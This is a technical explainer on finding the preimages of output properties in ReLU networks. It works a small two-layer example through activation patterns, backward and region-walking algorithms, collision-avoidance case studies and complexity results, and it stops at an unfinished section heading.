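# Finding the inputs that produce a given output in ReLU neural networks

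## ReLU networks, output properties and input conditions

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, into another, from which its users read off a decision. Computing the output for one input is quick, but finding all the inputs that lead to a given decision is much harder. For example, one might want to find every encounter between two aircraft in which a collision-avoidance network advises a left turn. If the network consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, linear inequalities on the input can exactly describe the set of inputs that lead to a decision. For networks of realistic size, this description is usually too long to compute, so researchers mostly look for simpler regions that provably lie inside the set or enclose it.

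The problem belongs to neural network verification, which aims to prove that a property holds at every point in a region of inputs. Testing covers only a finite sample, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network that does well on the sample may still fail elsewhere.

### From input to output

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), so a positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. A neuron is on if its output is above 0 and off otherwise. The output layer also takes a weighted sum but applies no ReLU. All the network's non-linearity therefore comes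 from hidden neurons switching on and off, and as long as none switches, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- first hidden layer: v11 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and v12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
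- second hidden layer: v21 = ReLU(0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12) and v22 = ReLU(−0.5·v11 + 0.1·v12)
- outputs: y1 = v21 − v22 and y2 = −v21 + v22

For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives v11 = 2 and v12 = 0. The second layer's sums before ReLU are 1 and −1, so v21 = 1 and v22 = 0, and the outputs are y1 = 1 and y2 = −1. The predicted class is the one with the higher score, here class 1. The same steps for four more inputs give the following values.

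| Input (x1, x2) | v11 | v12 | v21 | v22 | y1 | y2 | y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | yes |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | no |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no (tie) |
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no (tie) |

The inputs of class 1 fill an infinite area of the plane, so comparing regions by size requires a bounded domain. For this network, the domain is the square in which x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1, which has an area of 4. The point (4, 3) lies outside the square and serves only as a check on the arithmetic. Because the network has no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every value in the network by the same number. Every input outside the square therefore has a scaled-down version inside it with the same class. For example, the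 point (1, 0.75), a quarter of (4, 3), has the outputs −0.05 and 0.05 and the same class as (4, 3).

### Output properties

Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which converts scores called logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. One can therefore leave out the softmax and analyse the pure ReLU network, as Gopinath and colleagues do.

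An output property is a statement about the outputs, usually a set of linear inequalities. "The predicted class is c" means that yc > yj for every other class j. This gives nine inequalities for a network that recognises ten digits, and one, y1 > y2, for the running network. Other properties compare a score with a fixed threshold. A statement such as "class c does not have the lowest score" has a different form, because it is true if any other class scores lower. The permitted outputs are then everything outside a region defined by linear inequalities, which Liu and colleagues also allow.

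Whether the inequality is strict matters more than usual in the running network. With no biases to separate the two scores, both are 0 whenever the second hidden layer is off, and these ties cover about 1.12 of the square's area of 4. Under y1 > y2, a tie does not count as class 1. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for approximating sets of inputs, uses ≥ in its output properties, which would include every tie. Areas given for the running network use the strict inequality.

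Two families of aircraft collision-avoidance networks recur as test cases. ACAS Xu gives horizontal turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes its prototype as 45 ReLU networks, each with five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and five output scores. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. VCAS, an open-source system presented in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), advises on climbing and descending. It has nine networks, each with three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and nine output scores, and it gives the advisory with the highest score.

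The property "the advice is clear of conflict" therefore takes four inequalities with < in ACAS Xu and eight with > in VCAS. Both sets of networks are research prototypes that compress large lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational ACAS Xu relies on certified tables. A proof about the networks therefore does not carry over to the operational system.

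### The verification question and its inverse

The usual verification question is whether every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. A common instance is local robustness, where X contains all inputs within some small distance of a known example and Y contains the outputs with the example's class. For the running network, with the whole square as X and y1 > y2 as the property, the answer is no, because (−1, 0) is a counterexample. This point alone doesn't show how large the region of counterexamples is or where the property holds.

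The inverse question fixes only the output property and a domain. Its answer is the preimage, the set of all inputs in the domain whose output satisfies the property. An input condition is any formula on the input that guarantees the property. Gopinath and colleagues also call it a precondition, by analogy with software contracts, in which a precondition on a program's input guarantees a postcondition on its result. Verification and the inverse problem both concern statements of the form "if A holds of the input, then B holds of the output". Verification starts with a given A, whereas the inverse problem is to find one, and an ordinary verifier can check any candidate.

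The exact preimage is often impractical to compute, so it is approximated instead. An under-approximation is a region wholly inside the preimage. Membership in this region is a sufficient condition for the output property, because every input in it has the property, though inputs outside may have it too. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so membership is a necessary condition. Any input outside it lacks the property, but an input inside may or may not have it. Only the exact preimage gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

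For the running network, one can find an under-approximation by hand. Suppose x1 > 0 and x2 ≤ 0. Then x1 − x2 is positive and at least as large as x1 + x2, so v11 > 0 and v12 ≤ v11. The input to v21 is at least 0.5·v11 − 0.2·v11 = 0.3·v11 > 0, and the input to v22 is at most −0.4·v11 < 0. Hence v21 > 0 and v22 = 0, so y1 > y2. The lower right quarter of the square, with area 1, is therefore an under-approximation of the preimage. It misses part of the preimage, for instance (−0.5, −1), where the outputs are 0.25 and −0.25.

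Now suppose x1 ≤ x2. Then v11 = 0, so v21 receives only a negative contribution from v12 and is also 0. The outputs are y1 = −v22 and y2 = v22, so y1 cannot exceed y2. Every input of class 1 must therefore satisfy x1 > x2, and the half of the square below the diagonal, with area 2, is an over-approximation. It includes some inputs that lack the property, such as the tie at (0.5, 0.25). The same argument shows that x1 ≤ x2 is a sufficient condition for the network not to predict class 1. Under-approximations for a property and for its negation therefore bound the preimage from both sides.

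By these definitions, the empty set is an under-approximation of any preimage and the full domain is an over-approximation, so a region can be correct but useless. How useful it is depends on its size. Zhang and colleagues measure this by coverage, the volume of the region divided by the volume of the preimage. Coverage is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation, and values closer to 1 are better. The exact preimage of the network in the running example has an area of 12/7, or about 1.71, so the two hand-made regions have coverages of 0.58 and 1.17. For larger networks, they estimate the volume of the preimage by sampling, so the reported coverage is also an estimate, although the containment is still proved.

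### What a decision procedure returns

A decision procedure is a solver that takes a network, an input condition A and an output property B, and determines whether A implies B. Most such solvers search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies A but not B. If none exists, the result is "unsatisfiable" and the implication holds for every input. If one exists, the result is "satisfiable" and the solver returns the counterexample. On the running network, the condition x1 > 0 and x2 ≤ 0 gives "unsatisfiable", while x1 > x2 gives "satisfiable", with (0.5, 0.25) as a possible counterexample. To confirm that A is an over-approximation, the solver searches instead for an input that satisfies B but not A.

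Sometimes a solver returns no result, because the problem is NP-complete and solvers work under a time limit. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, produced proofs, counterexamples and timeouts on the ACAS Xu networks. One property required the score of the clear-of-conflict advisory to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder was distant and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Another property required that, under similar conditions, clear of conflict never have the worst score of the five advisories. It held for only one of the 36 networks tested, and Reluplex found counterexamples for the other 35. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample shows that a network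 violates the property as written, but the property itself may be wrong.

Solvers differ in how reliable their results are. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. They list termination, which means that the solver always finishes after finitely many steps, as a separate requirement. All the methods in their survey are sound and terminate, but several give up completeness for speed.

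The running network shows how interval arithmetic, a sound method, can be incomplete. Let x1 run from 0.1 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 0. The property holds throughout this box, which lies inside the lower right quarter. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. It puts v11 between 0.1 and 2 and v12 between 0 and 1, and therefore v21 between 0 and 1 and v22 between 0 and 0.05. Since y1 − y2 equals 2·(v21 − v22), its computed range is −0.1 to 2, so the method cannot confirm that it is positive. The method fails here because it combines v11 = 0.1 with v12 = 1. No input in the box produces both, because the first value requires the input (0.1, 0) and the second requires (1, 0).

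When the aim is to find input conditions, an unsound check is much worse than an incomplete one. An unsound check may accept a false condition, which makes the guarantee worthless, while an incomplete check rejects some correct conditions and so finds a smaller region than it might have. The field's annual competition has a similar asymmetry in its scoring. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

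A sound algorithm can lose its guarantee when the computer running it rounds numbers. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if the input and the output of a reference run meet the specification exactly. If the output meets it only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also rounds its numbers. The disputed cases lie very close to the boundary of a property.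 If the property concerns the predicted class, these are inputs whose two best scores are almost equal.

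## Activation patterns and the exact preimage

A solver can check a candidate region, but the region has to come from another method. In a ReLU network, candidate regions can come from the on/off states of the hidden neurons. Inputs that produce the same states form a region with flat sides, on which the output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). Finding the inputs in each region that produce the given output, and combining them across all regions, gives the exact preimage.

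### Complete, partial and closed patterns

An activation pattern marks some or all of the hidden neurons as on or off. It is complete if it covers every hidden neuron and partial otherwise. An input follows a pattern if it puts every neuron the pattern covers in its assigned state. Each input follows exactly one complete pattern, which Gopinath and colleagues call its activation signature. In the running network, the signature of (1, 0) is v11 on, v12 on, v21 on and v22 off.

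A pattern is closed if, for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through other layers. Complete patterns are closed, and so is any pattern that fixes only neurons in the first hidden layer, since only the input feeds into those. The pattern "v22 off" is not closed, because it leaves v11 and v12 free.

This pattern shows why closure matters. Both (−1, 1) and (1, 0) leave v22 off, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) turns it on, with a value of 0.05. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the inputs that follow this pattern do not form one. Linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising a linear function under linear inequalities, can directly search a region defined by a single list of such inequalities. A region defined this way is always convex, so a non-convex region has to be split up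 before linear programming can search it.

### Why a closed pattern describes a convex region

Gopinath and colleagues prove that an input follows a closed pattern exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one for each neuron the pattern fixes. The inequality is w·x + b > 0 if the neuron is on and w·x + b ≤ 0 if it is off. Each inequality restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary, so the set of inputs that satisfy all of them is convex.

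The proof shows by induction over the layers that, for all inputs that follow the pattern, the sum entering each fixed neuron is an affine function of the input. In the first hidden layer this is true by definition. Suppose it holds for all fixed neurons up to some layer, and let N be a fixed neuron in the next one. Because the pattern is closed, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into N. Each of these neurons outputs 0 if it is off and its own sum if it is on, and that sum is affine by assumption. The sum entering N is a weighted combination of these outputs plus a bias, so it is also affine. The pattern requires this sum to be positive if N is on and at most 0 if N is off.

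The converse also follows layer by layer. If an input satisfies all the inequalities, those for the first layer ensure that its fixed neurons are in their prescribed states. The affine expressions for the second layer are then correct for this input, so the second layer's inequalities ensure the same for its fixed neurons, and so on through the remaining layers.

If the pattern were not closed, N could receive the output of a free neuron. That output is max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0, so the sum entering N would generally have one too.

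### The affine map inside a complete pattern

With a complete pattern, the same argument extends to the output layer, so the whole network is affine on the pattern's region. The network need not be affine on the region of a closed pattern that is only partial. For example, the pattern "v11 on, v12 on" describes a convex region, the right-hand quarter of the square between the two diagonals, but v21 and v22 still switch on and off inside it.

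To compute the affine map, one replaces each ReLU layer by a diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying by this matrix keeps the sums of the active neurons and deletes the others. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write the network as a product of such matrices and the weight matrices. For two hidden layers and no biases, the product is

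y = W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1 · x

where W1, W2 and W3 hold the weights and D1 and D2 encode the pattern. For networks with biases, Vincent and Schwager append a constant 1 to the vector of each layer and add the biases to the weight matrix as an extra column.

For the signature of (1, 0), D1 changes nothing because both neurons of the first layer are on. The product W2 · W1 gives the sums entering the second layer, 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 for v21 and −0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2 for v22. D2 sets v22 to zero, and the output layer gives y1 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 and y2 = −y1. At (1, 0) the scores are 0.3 and −0.3, as in the direct calculation. The same formula applies to every input with this signature, for instance (0.5, −0.25), where y1 is 0.325.

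If an output property consists of linear inequalities on y, substituting the affine map for y turns each one into a linear inequality on x. Together with the inequalities of the pattern, these describe exactly the inputs that follow the pattern and whose outputs satisfy the property. These inputs form a convex piece, which may be empty. The piece is still convex if the property is convex but has a curved boundary, because the preimage of a convex set under an affine map is convex.

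*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes it as well established that a ReLU network's linear regions are polyhedra that together fill the input space. A polyhedron is a region defined by linear inequalities and, unlike a polytope, may be unbounded. Since every input belongs to exactly one complete pattern, the exact preimage of a convex property is the union of the pieces for all complete patterns. Only realisable patterns, those that at least one input follows, can contribute a piece. A property such as "class c does not have the lowest score" is a union of convex sets, so one can find the preimage of each set separately and take their union.

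### The running network in full

Four hidden neurons allow 2⁴ = 16 complete patterns, but only six occur in the running network. The sums entering v21 and v22 add up to −0.1·v12, which is never positive, so these two neurons cannot both be on. If v11 and v12 are both off, the second layer receives only zeros and is also off. If only v11 is on, v21 must be on and v22 off. If only v12 is on, v21 must be off and v22 on. The second layer has more than one possible state only when v11 and v12 are both on.

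| v11, v12, v21, v22 | Region | Area in the square | y1 | y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off, off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 | no (tie) |
| off, on, off, on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | 1 | −0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 | no |
| on, off, on, off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | yes |
| on, on, on, off | x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 < (3/7)·x1 | 5/7 | 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 | yes |
| on, on, off, off | x1 > 0 and (3/7)·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ (2/3)·x1 | 5/42 | 0 | no (tie) |
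| on, on, off, on | (2/3)·x1 < x2 < x1 | 1/6 | 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 | no |

The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles of area 1. The first three rows of the table are the left, upper and lower triangles, and the last three rows divide up the right-hand one. Inside the right-hand triangle, v21 is on if 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 > 0, that is, x2 < (3/7)·x1. So v21 is on in the smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 3/7). The base of this triangle, its vertical side, has length 10/7 and its height is 1, so its area is 5/7. The six areas add up to 4, the area of the square.

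The preimage of y1 > y2 consists of the two regions marked "yes":

- x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, with area 1
- x1 + x2 > 0 and (3/7)·x1 > x2, with area 5/7

The exact preimage has an area of 12/7, about 43% of the square. The lower right quarter, the under-approximation found by hand, covers half of the first piece and an area of 1/2 in the second.

The two pieces meet along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0 and together form a single convex region, defined by the inequalities x1 > x2 and 3·x1 > 7·x2. The exact answer can thus be simpler than the list of pieces used to assemble it. The hand-made over-approximation used only the first inequality, x1 > x2.

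The opposite property, y1 ≤ y2, is also convex, but its preimage is not. The points (−1, −1) and (1, 0.5) are both ties, so they are in the preimage. Their midpoint (0, −0.25) has scores 0.125 and −0.125, so it belongs to class 1 and is outside the preimage. No single list of linear inequalities can therefore describe this preimage, and it has to be written as a union of pieces.

In this network, each region lies entirely inside or entirely outside the preimage, because the states of v21 and v22 determine the sign of y1 − y2. Usually, the preimage contains only part of some regions. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.4, 0) have the same signature, but the property y1 > 0.15 holds at the first and not at the second, where y1 is 0.12.

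### Working backwards through the layers

For four neurons, it is possible to list all complete patterns and test each one. An alternative is to start from the output property and work backwards one layer at a time. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute, from the weights, all inputs that produce a given set of activities in a layer. Earlier work had used heuristic optimisation to reconstruct such inputs. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) extended the idea from a single output point to a set of outputs, as required by properties such as "the advice is a strong left turn".

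The method alternates between two operations. Suppose the current set consists of all y with A·y ≤ b. To pull it back through an affine layer y = W·x + a, we substitute W·x + a for y, which gives A·W·x ≤ b − A·a. The number of inequalities stays the same, and W need not be invertible.

To go back through a ReLU layer with n neurons, we consider separately each choice of which of its n sums are positive. In each case, we replace the negative sums by 0 in the inequalities, keep the positive sums, and add n inequalities to record the signs. This can turn one polyhedron into up to 2ⁿ, though many of them are often empty. We then take each nonempty polyhedron back through the preceding affine layer and repeat the process until we reach the input.

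For the running network, the property y1 > y2 becomes v21 > v22 behind the output layer. Write z21 and z22 for the sums entering v21 and v22. The four cases of the second ReLU layer are then:

- both positive: the condition is z21 > z22 > 0
- only z21 positive: the condition z21 > 0 holds automatically
- only z22 positive: the condition 0 > z22 is contradictory
- neither positive: the condition 0 > 0 is false

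Two sets remain, which can be described in terms of the first layer's outputs. The set with both sums positive contains points such as v11 = −1, v12 = −4, for which z21 = 0.3 and z22 = 0.1. All of its points have a negative v11, which no ReLU can output, so the procedure eliminates this set at the first ReLU layer. The other set, v12 < 2.5·v11 and v12 ≤ 5·v11, remains in two of that layer's four cases. If only v11 is on, the inequalities hold automatically, which gives the piece x1 > x2 with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. If both neurons are on, the first inequality becomes x1 + x2 < 2.5·(x1 − x2), which simplifies to x2 < (3/7)·x1. These are the same two pieces as in the table. A weakness of working backwards is that it can carry along sets that no input reaches, which an earlier layer then has to eliminate.

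Matoba and Fleuret use ≥ rather than >. Under their convention, the case where neither sum is positive would remain and add both tie regions, raising the area from 12/7 to 17/6, about 2.83.

Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so the same two operations cover them. Max pooling can be built from affine and ReLU layers, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Matoba and Fleuret also give a formula for residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output.

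Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trace the underlying result to an earlier algorithm by Maire, which pulled unions of polyhedra back through networks with arbitrary activation functions but in general gave only an approximate answer. They suggest that the work remained little known because piecewise affine activations such as the ReLU were not in use at the time. Their own version simplifies the case in which all sums of a layer are at most 0. The layer then outputs only zeros, so no inequalities need transforming. If the target set contains the zero vector, the preimage includes all the inputs in this case, and otherwise it includes none of them.

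Matoba and Fleuret applied their method to a horizontal collision-avoidance system with five turn advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer had analysed such a system by dividing its input space into cells, and a cell on the boundary between two advisories must count as allowing both. Matoba and Fleuret estimated how often this happens by counting the cells whose corners receive different advisories. These made up 5.1% of cells when each of three dimensions was divided into 40, and 1.0% when each was divided into 200. An exact preimage needs no grid, so it avoids this error, which otherwise builds up as an encounter is simulated over many time steps. They demonstrated the method on a small network of 16 neurons that agreed with the lookup table on about 96% of inputs, and they fixed the angle between the aircraft so that only two inputs remained. They conjectured that computing a preimage takes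 roughly as much computation as one verification query, but did not prove it.

### Walking from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, works in the input space from the start. It takes an input, reads off its activation signature and writes down the inequalities that define its region. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, so the algorithm uses linear programs to find the ones that form sides of the region. Each side borders a neighbouring region, and a rule determines which neurons switch there, which gives the neighbour's signature without a search. The algorithm repeats these steps for each new region until it has covered the whole domain.

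In the running network, the signature at (1, 0) gives four inequalities, but only x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 < (3/7)·x1 form sides of the region. Crossing either side switches a single neuron. Crossing the first turns v12 off and leads to the other piece of the preimage, while crossing the second turns v21 off and leads to the narrow region of ties.

Elsewhere, two neurons switch at once. At the boundary between the upper and left triangles, v12 and v22 both fall to 0, because v22's only positive contribution comes from v12. Switching off v12 alone would give the pattern off, off, off, on, which no input produces. A rule that always switched only one neuron would fail here. Vincent and Schwager prove that their rule finds the correct neighbour.

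For each region, the algorithm computes the affine map and intersects the region with the output property, so it can add a finished piece of the preimage at every step. Whenever it stops, the pieces found so far form an under-approximation. If it stopped after the region of (1, 0), it would have found an area of 5/7, which is a coverage of 5/12, or about 0.42. If it visited the lower triangle next, it would have the complete preimage after two of the six regions, but it would have to visit the other four to establish that nothing was missing.

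Vincent and Schwager contrast this with methods that work layer by layer and produce nothing usable if they run out of memory before finishing. Their algorithm can also move finished regions to external storage and keep only the list of on/off states in memory. The difference comes partly from the order in which the work is done. A backward method could also trace one polyhedron all the way to the input before starting the next, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages. It might still spend a long time on polyhedra that turn out to be empty, whereas a walk through the input space visits only realisable patterns.

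In one of their examples, a randomly initialised network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each had 166 regions, compared with 2²⁰ (about a million) conceivable patterns. The largest system they analysed, which steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images, had around 100,000 regions. On a safety property of the ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm found unsafe inputs faster than a leading exact method because it could stop at the first unsafe region.

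### The inputs behind a single output

Output properties normally allow a range of scores. The preimage of a single output point shows how much information about the input the network discards. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, worked out the possible preimages for one ReLU layer. Each neuron with a positive output gives an equation, because its sum before the ReLU must equal that output. Each neuron with output 0 gives only an inequality, because its sum can be anything up to 0.

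The preimage is a single point if the equations alone determine the input, which requires as many independent equations as there are input coordinates. In the first layer of the running network, the output v11 = 1, v12 = 1 gives x1 − x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1, whose only solution is (1, 0).

With fewer independent equations, the input can move in some directions without changing any positive output, and the preimage is bounded only if the inequalities limit movement in all of these directions. For the output v11 = 2, v12 = 0, the conditions are x1 − x2 = 2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The solutions form a half-line that starts at (1, −1) and extends down and to the left indefinitely. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(−x1 − 1), with output 0 would require x1 ≥ −1 and cut the half-line to the segment from (1, −1) to (−1, −3), which is bounded but still contains infinitely many points.

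Behrmann and colleagues test for this using the weight vectors of the neurons with output 0, keeping only their components along the directions that the equations leave free. The preimage is bounded exactly when every free direction increases the sum of at least one of these neurons, because moving far enough in that direction eventually turns a neuron on. A linear program can check this condition. Even when there are too few equations to determine a single point, the inequalities could reduce the preimage to one, but their boundaries would have to meet exactly there, which is very unlikely unless someone designs the weights that way.

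They tested the theory on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, with a ReLU layer of 3,500 neurons. Test images that produced fewer than 723 positive outputs had unbounded preimages, and they assumed that images with at least 784 had unique preimages. Between those counts, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded. When a preimage was bounded but not unique, the equations constrained the image so tightly that the remaining possible changes were imperceptible. In a smaller network, whose first layer had 100 neurons, they altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6 or a 4 without changing any of that layer's outputs, so the later layers could not distinguish the altered image from the original.

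For a network with several layers, the solutions from different regions join up. Carlsson and colleagues describe the general form as a piecewise linear surface that may have several branches. In the running network, the inputs that produce the scores (0.3, −0.3) form a line with one bend, at (0.3, −0.3), where v12 switches on. The line runs from (−0.4, −1) through the bend to (1, 0) and continues beyond the square at both ends. Every input in two of the regions produces the scores (0, 0).

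In some networks, every output comes from exactly one input. Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find that several trained networks were homeomorphisms (continuous functions with a continuous inverse), although nobody had designed them to be. They use this property to compute preimages faster. In a model of an oscillator, this made it 16 times faster to find the starting states that lead to a stable equilibrium.

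### The cost on a small collision-avoidance system

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) tests Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on VCAS networks. The method computed the set of inputs for which the first of the nine advisories has the highest score or ties for it. On average, this preimage consisted of 131 polytopes and took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) to compute on a desktop with an eight-core processor. Approximate methods took seconds or less on the same task but covered only about 90% of the preimage.

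These networks are far smaller than the VCAS networks with five hidden layers. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which reports the same 131 polytopes, describes the networks as having a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. They take four inputs, but the intruder's climb rate was fixed at 30, so only three varied.

A layer of 21 neurons has 2²¹, or 2,097,152, activation patterns. Most are not realisable, because 21 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 1,562 regions. The running time averages about 3 milliseconds per pattern over all the patterns, so a program that tests every one could well take this long. A program that visited only realisable patterns would have far fewer to examine, so the running time reflects one implementation and is not a lower limit for exact computation.

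Matoba and Fleuret's method returns general polytopes, whose sides can have any slope, although Marzari and colleagues state that all the methods they compare return boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Also, 131 may not be the smallest number of polytopes that can describe the preimage exactly. The method produces one polytope for each pattern that contributes, and neighbouring polytopes can sometimes merge into one, as the two pieces of the running network do.

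## How hard the problem is

Exact computation took hours on the small VCAS networks. A better implementation would be faster, but some of that time seems unavoidable. Complexity theorists measure how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the algorithm's input, which here is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property. They call polynomial growth, such as n³, efficient and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, inefficient. Finding input conditions can involve four tasks of differing difficulty: checking a condition, counting the inputs that have the property, computing a volume and shortening an activation pattern.

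### Checking one condition

Deciding whether "A implies B" has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

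Katz and colleagues gave a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but their arguments for membership in NP and for NP-hardness both had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, since one can run the network on it and check the output, but they set no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use an activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can find a counterexample in polynomial time if the pattern allows one. The search therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, because the number of patterns is then bounded too.

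Both proofs show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not a" as 1 − a. For the clause "a or b or c", it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied.

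This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values such as 0.5. For example, no assignment satisfies all eight clauses that combine a, b and c with every possible choice of negations, yet the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes every clause output 1. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange point out that this component allows every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes |x − 0.5| − 0.5, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value, as max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

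They also show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. For the single clause "a or b or c", with all inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes

y = |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

The first three terms add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the last term is 0 only if the clause is satisfied. So y reaches 1.5 at (1, 0, 0) but only 0.5 at (0, 0, 0). With more clauses, the network subtracts one such term for each. The problem is still NP-complete even when weights and biases can take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

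A counterexample is short evidence that a condition is wrong, but no equally short evidence is known for showing that a condition is correct. Showing that no counterexample exists may require an exponentially long proof.

### Counting the inputs

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs violate a property, rather than whether any does. Over the real numbers the count is usually infinite, so they count only inputs on a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's number format allows. Their example has two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. Of these, 8,951 (87.7%) violate the property.

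For the running network, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 441 points in the square, and 183 of them (41.5%) satisfy y1 > y2. With steps of 0.01, 17,257 of the 40,401 points do (42.7%). The exact preimage covers 3/7 of the square, or 42.9%.

The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in #P efficiently. Such a problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one, because the count shows whether any certificate exists. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-hard by matching each assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula with exactly one input. This match fails for the construction they refer to, by Katz and colleagues, because it also admits fractional inputs, but it holds for Sälzer and Lange's network. In the example with one clause, seven of the eight assignments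 satisfy the clause, and y reaches 1.5 at exactly seven inputs.

To compute an exact count, Marzari and colleagues use a solver to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input without one. If it contains both, they halve the box and repeat. Otherwise, either every input in the box is a violation or none is. For the network in the running example, the preimage has sloping sides, so the boxes along them must be halved until they reach the grid's resolution. Halving the grid step roughly doubles the number of these boxes. With five inputs, it would multiply the number by about 16.

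Listing the whole preimage as separate boxes would also give the count, so exact enumeration is #P-hard too. Methods that allow a small share of wrongly included inputs can avoid this difficulty.

### Computing a volume

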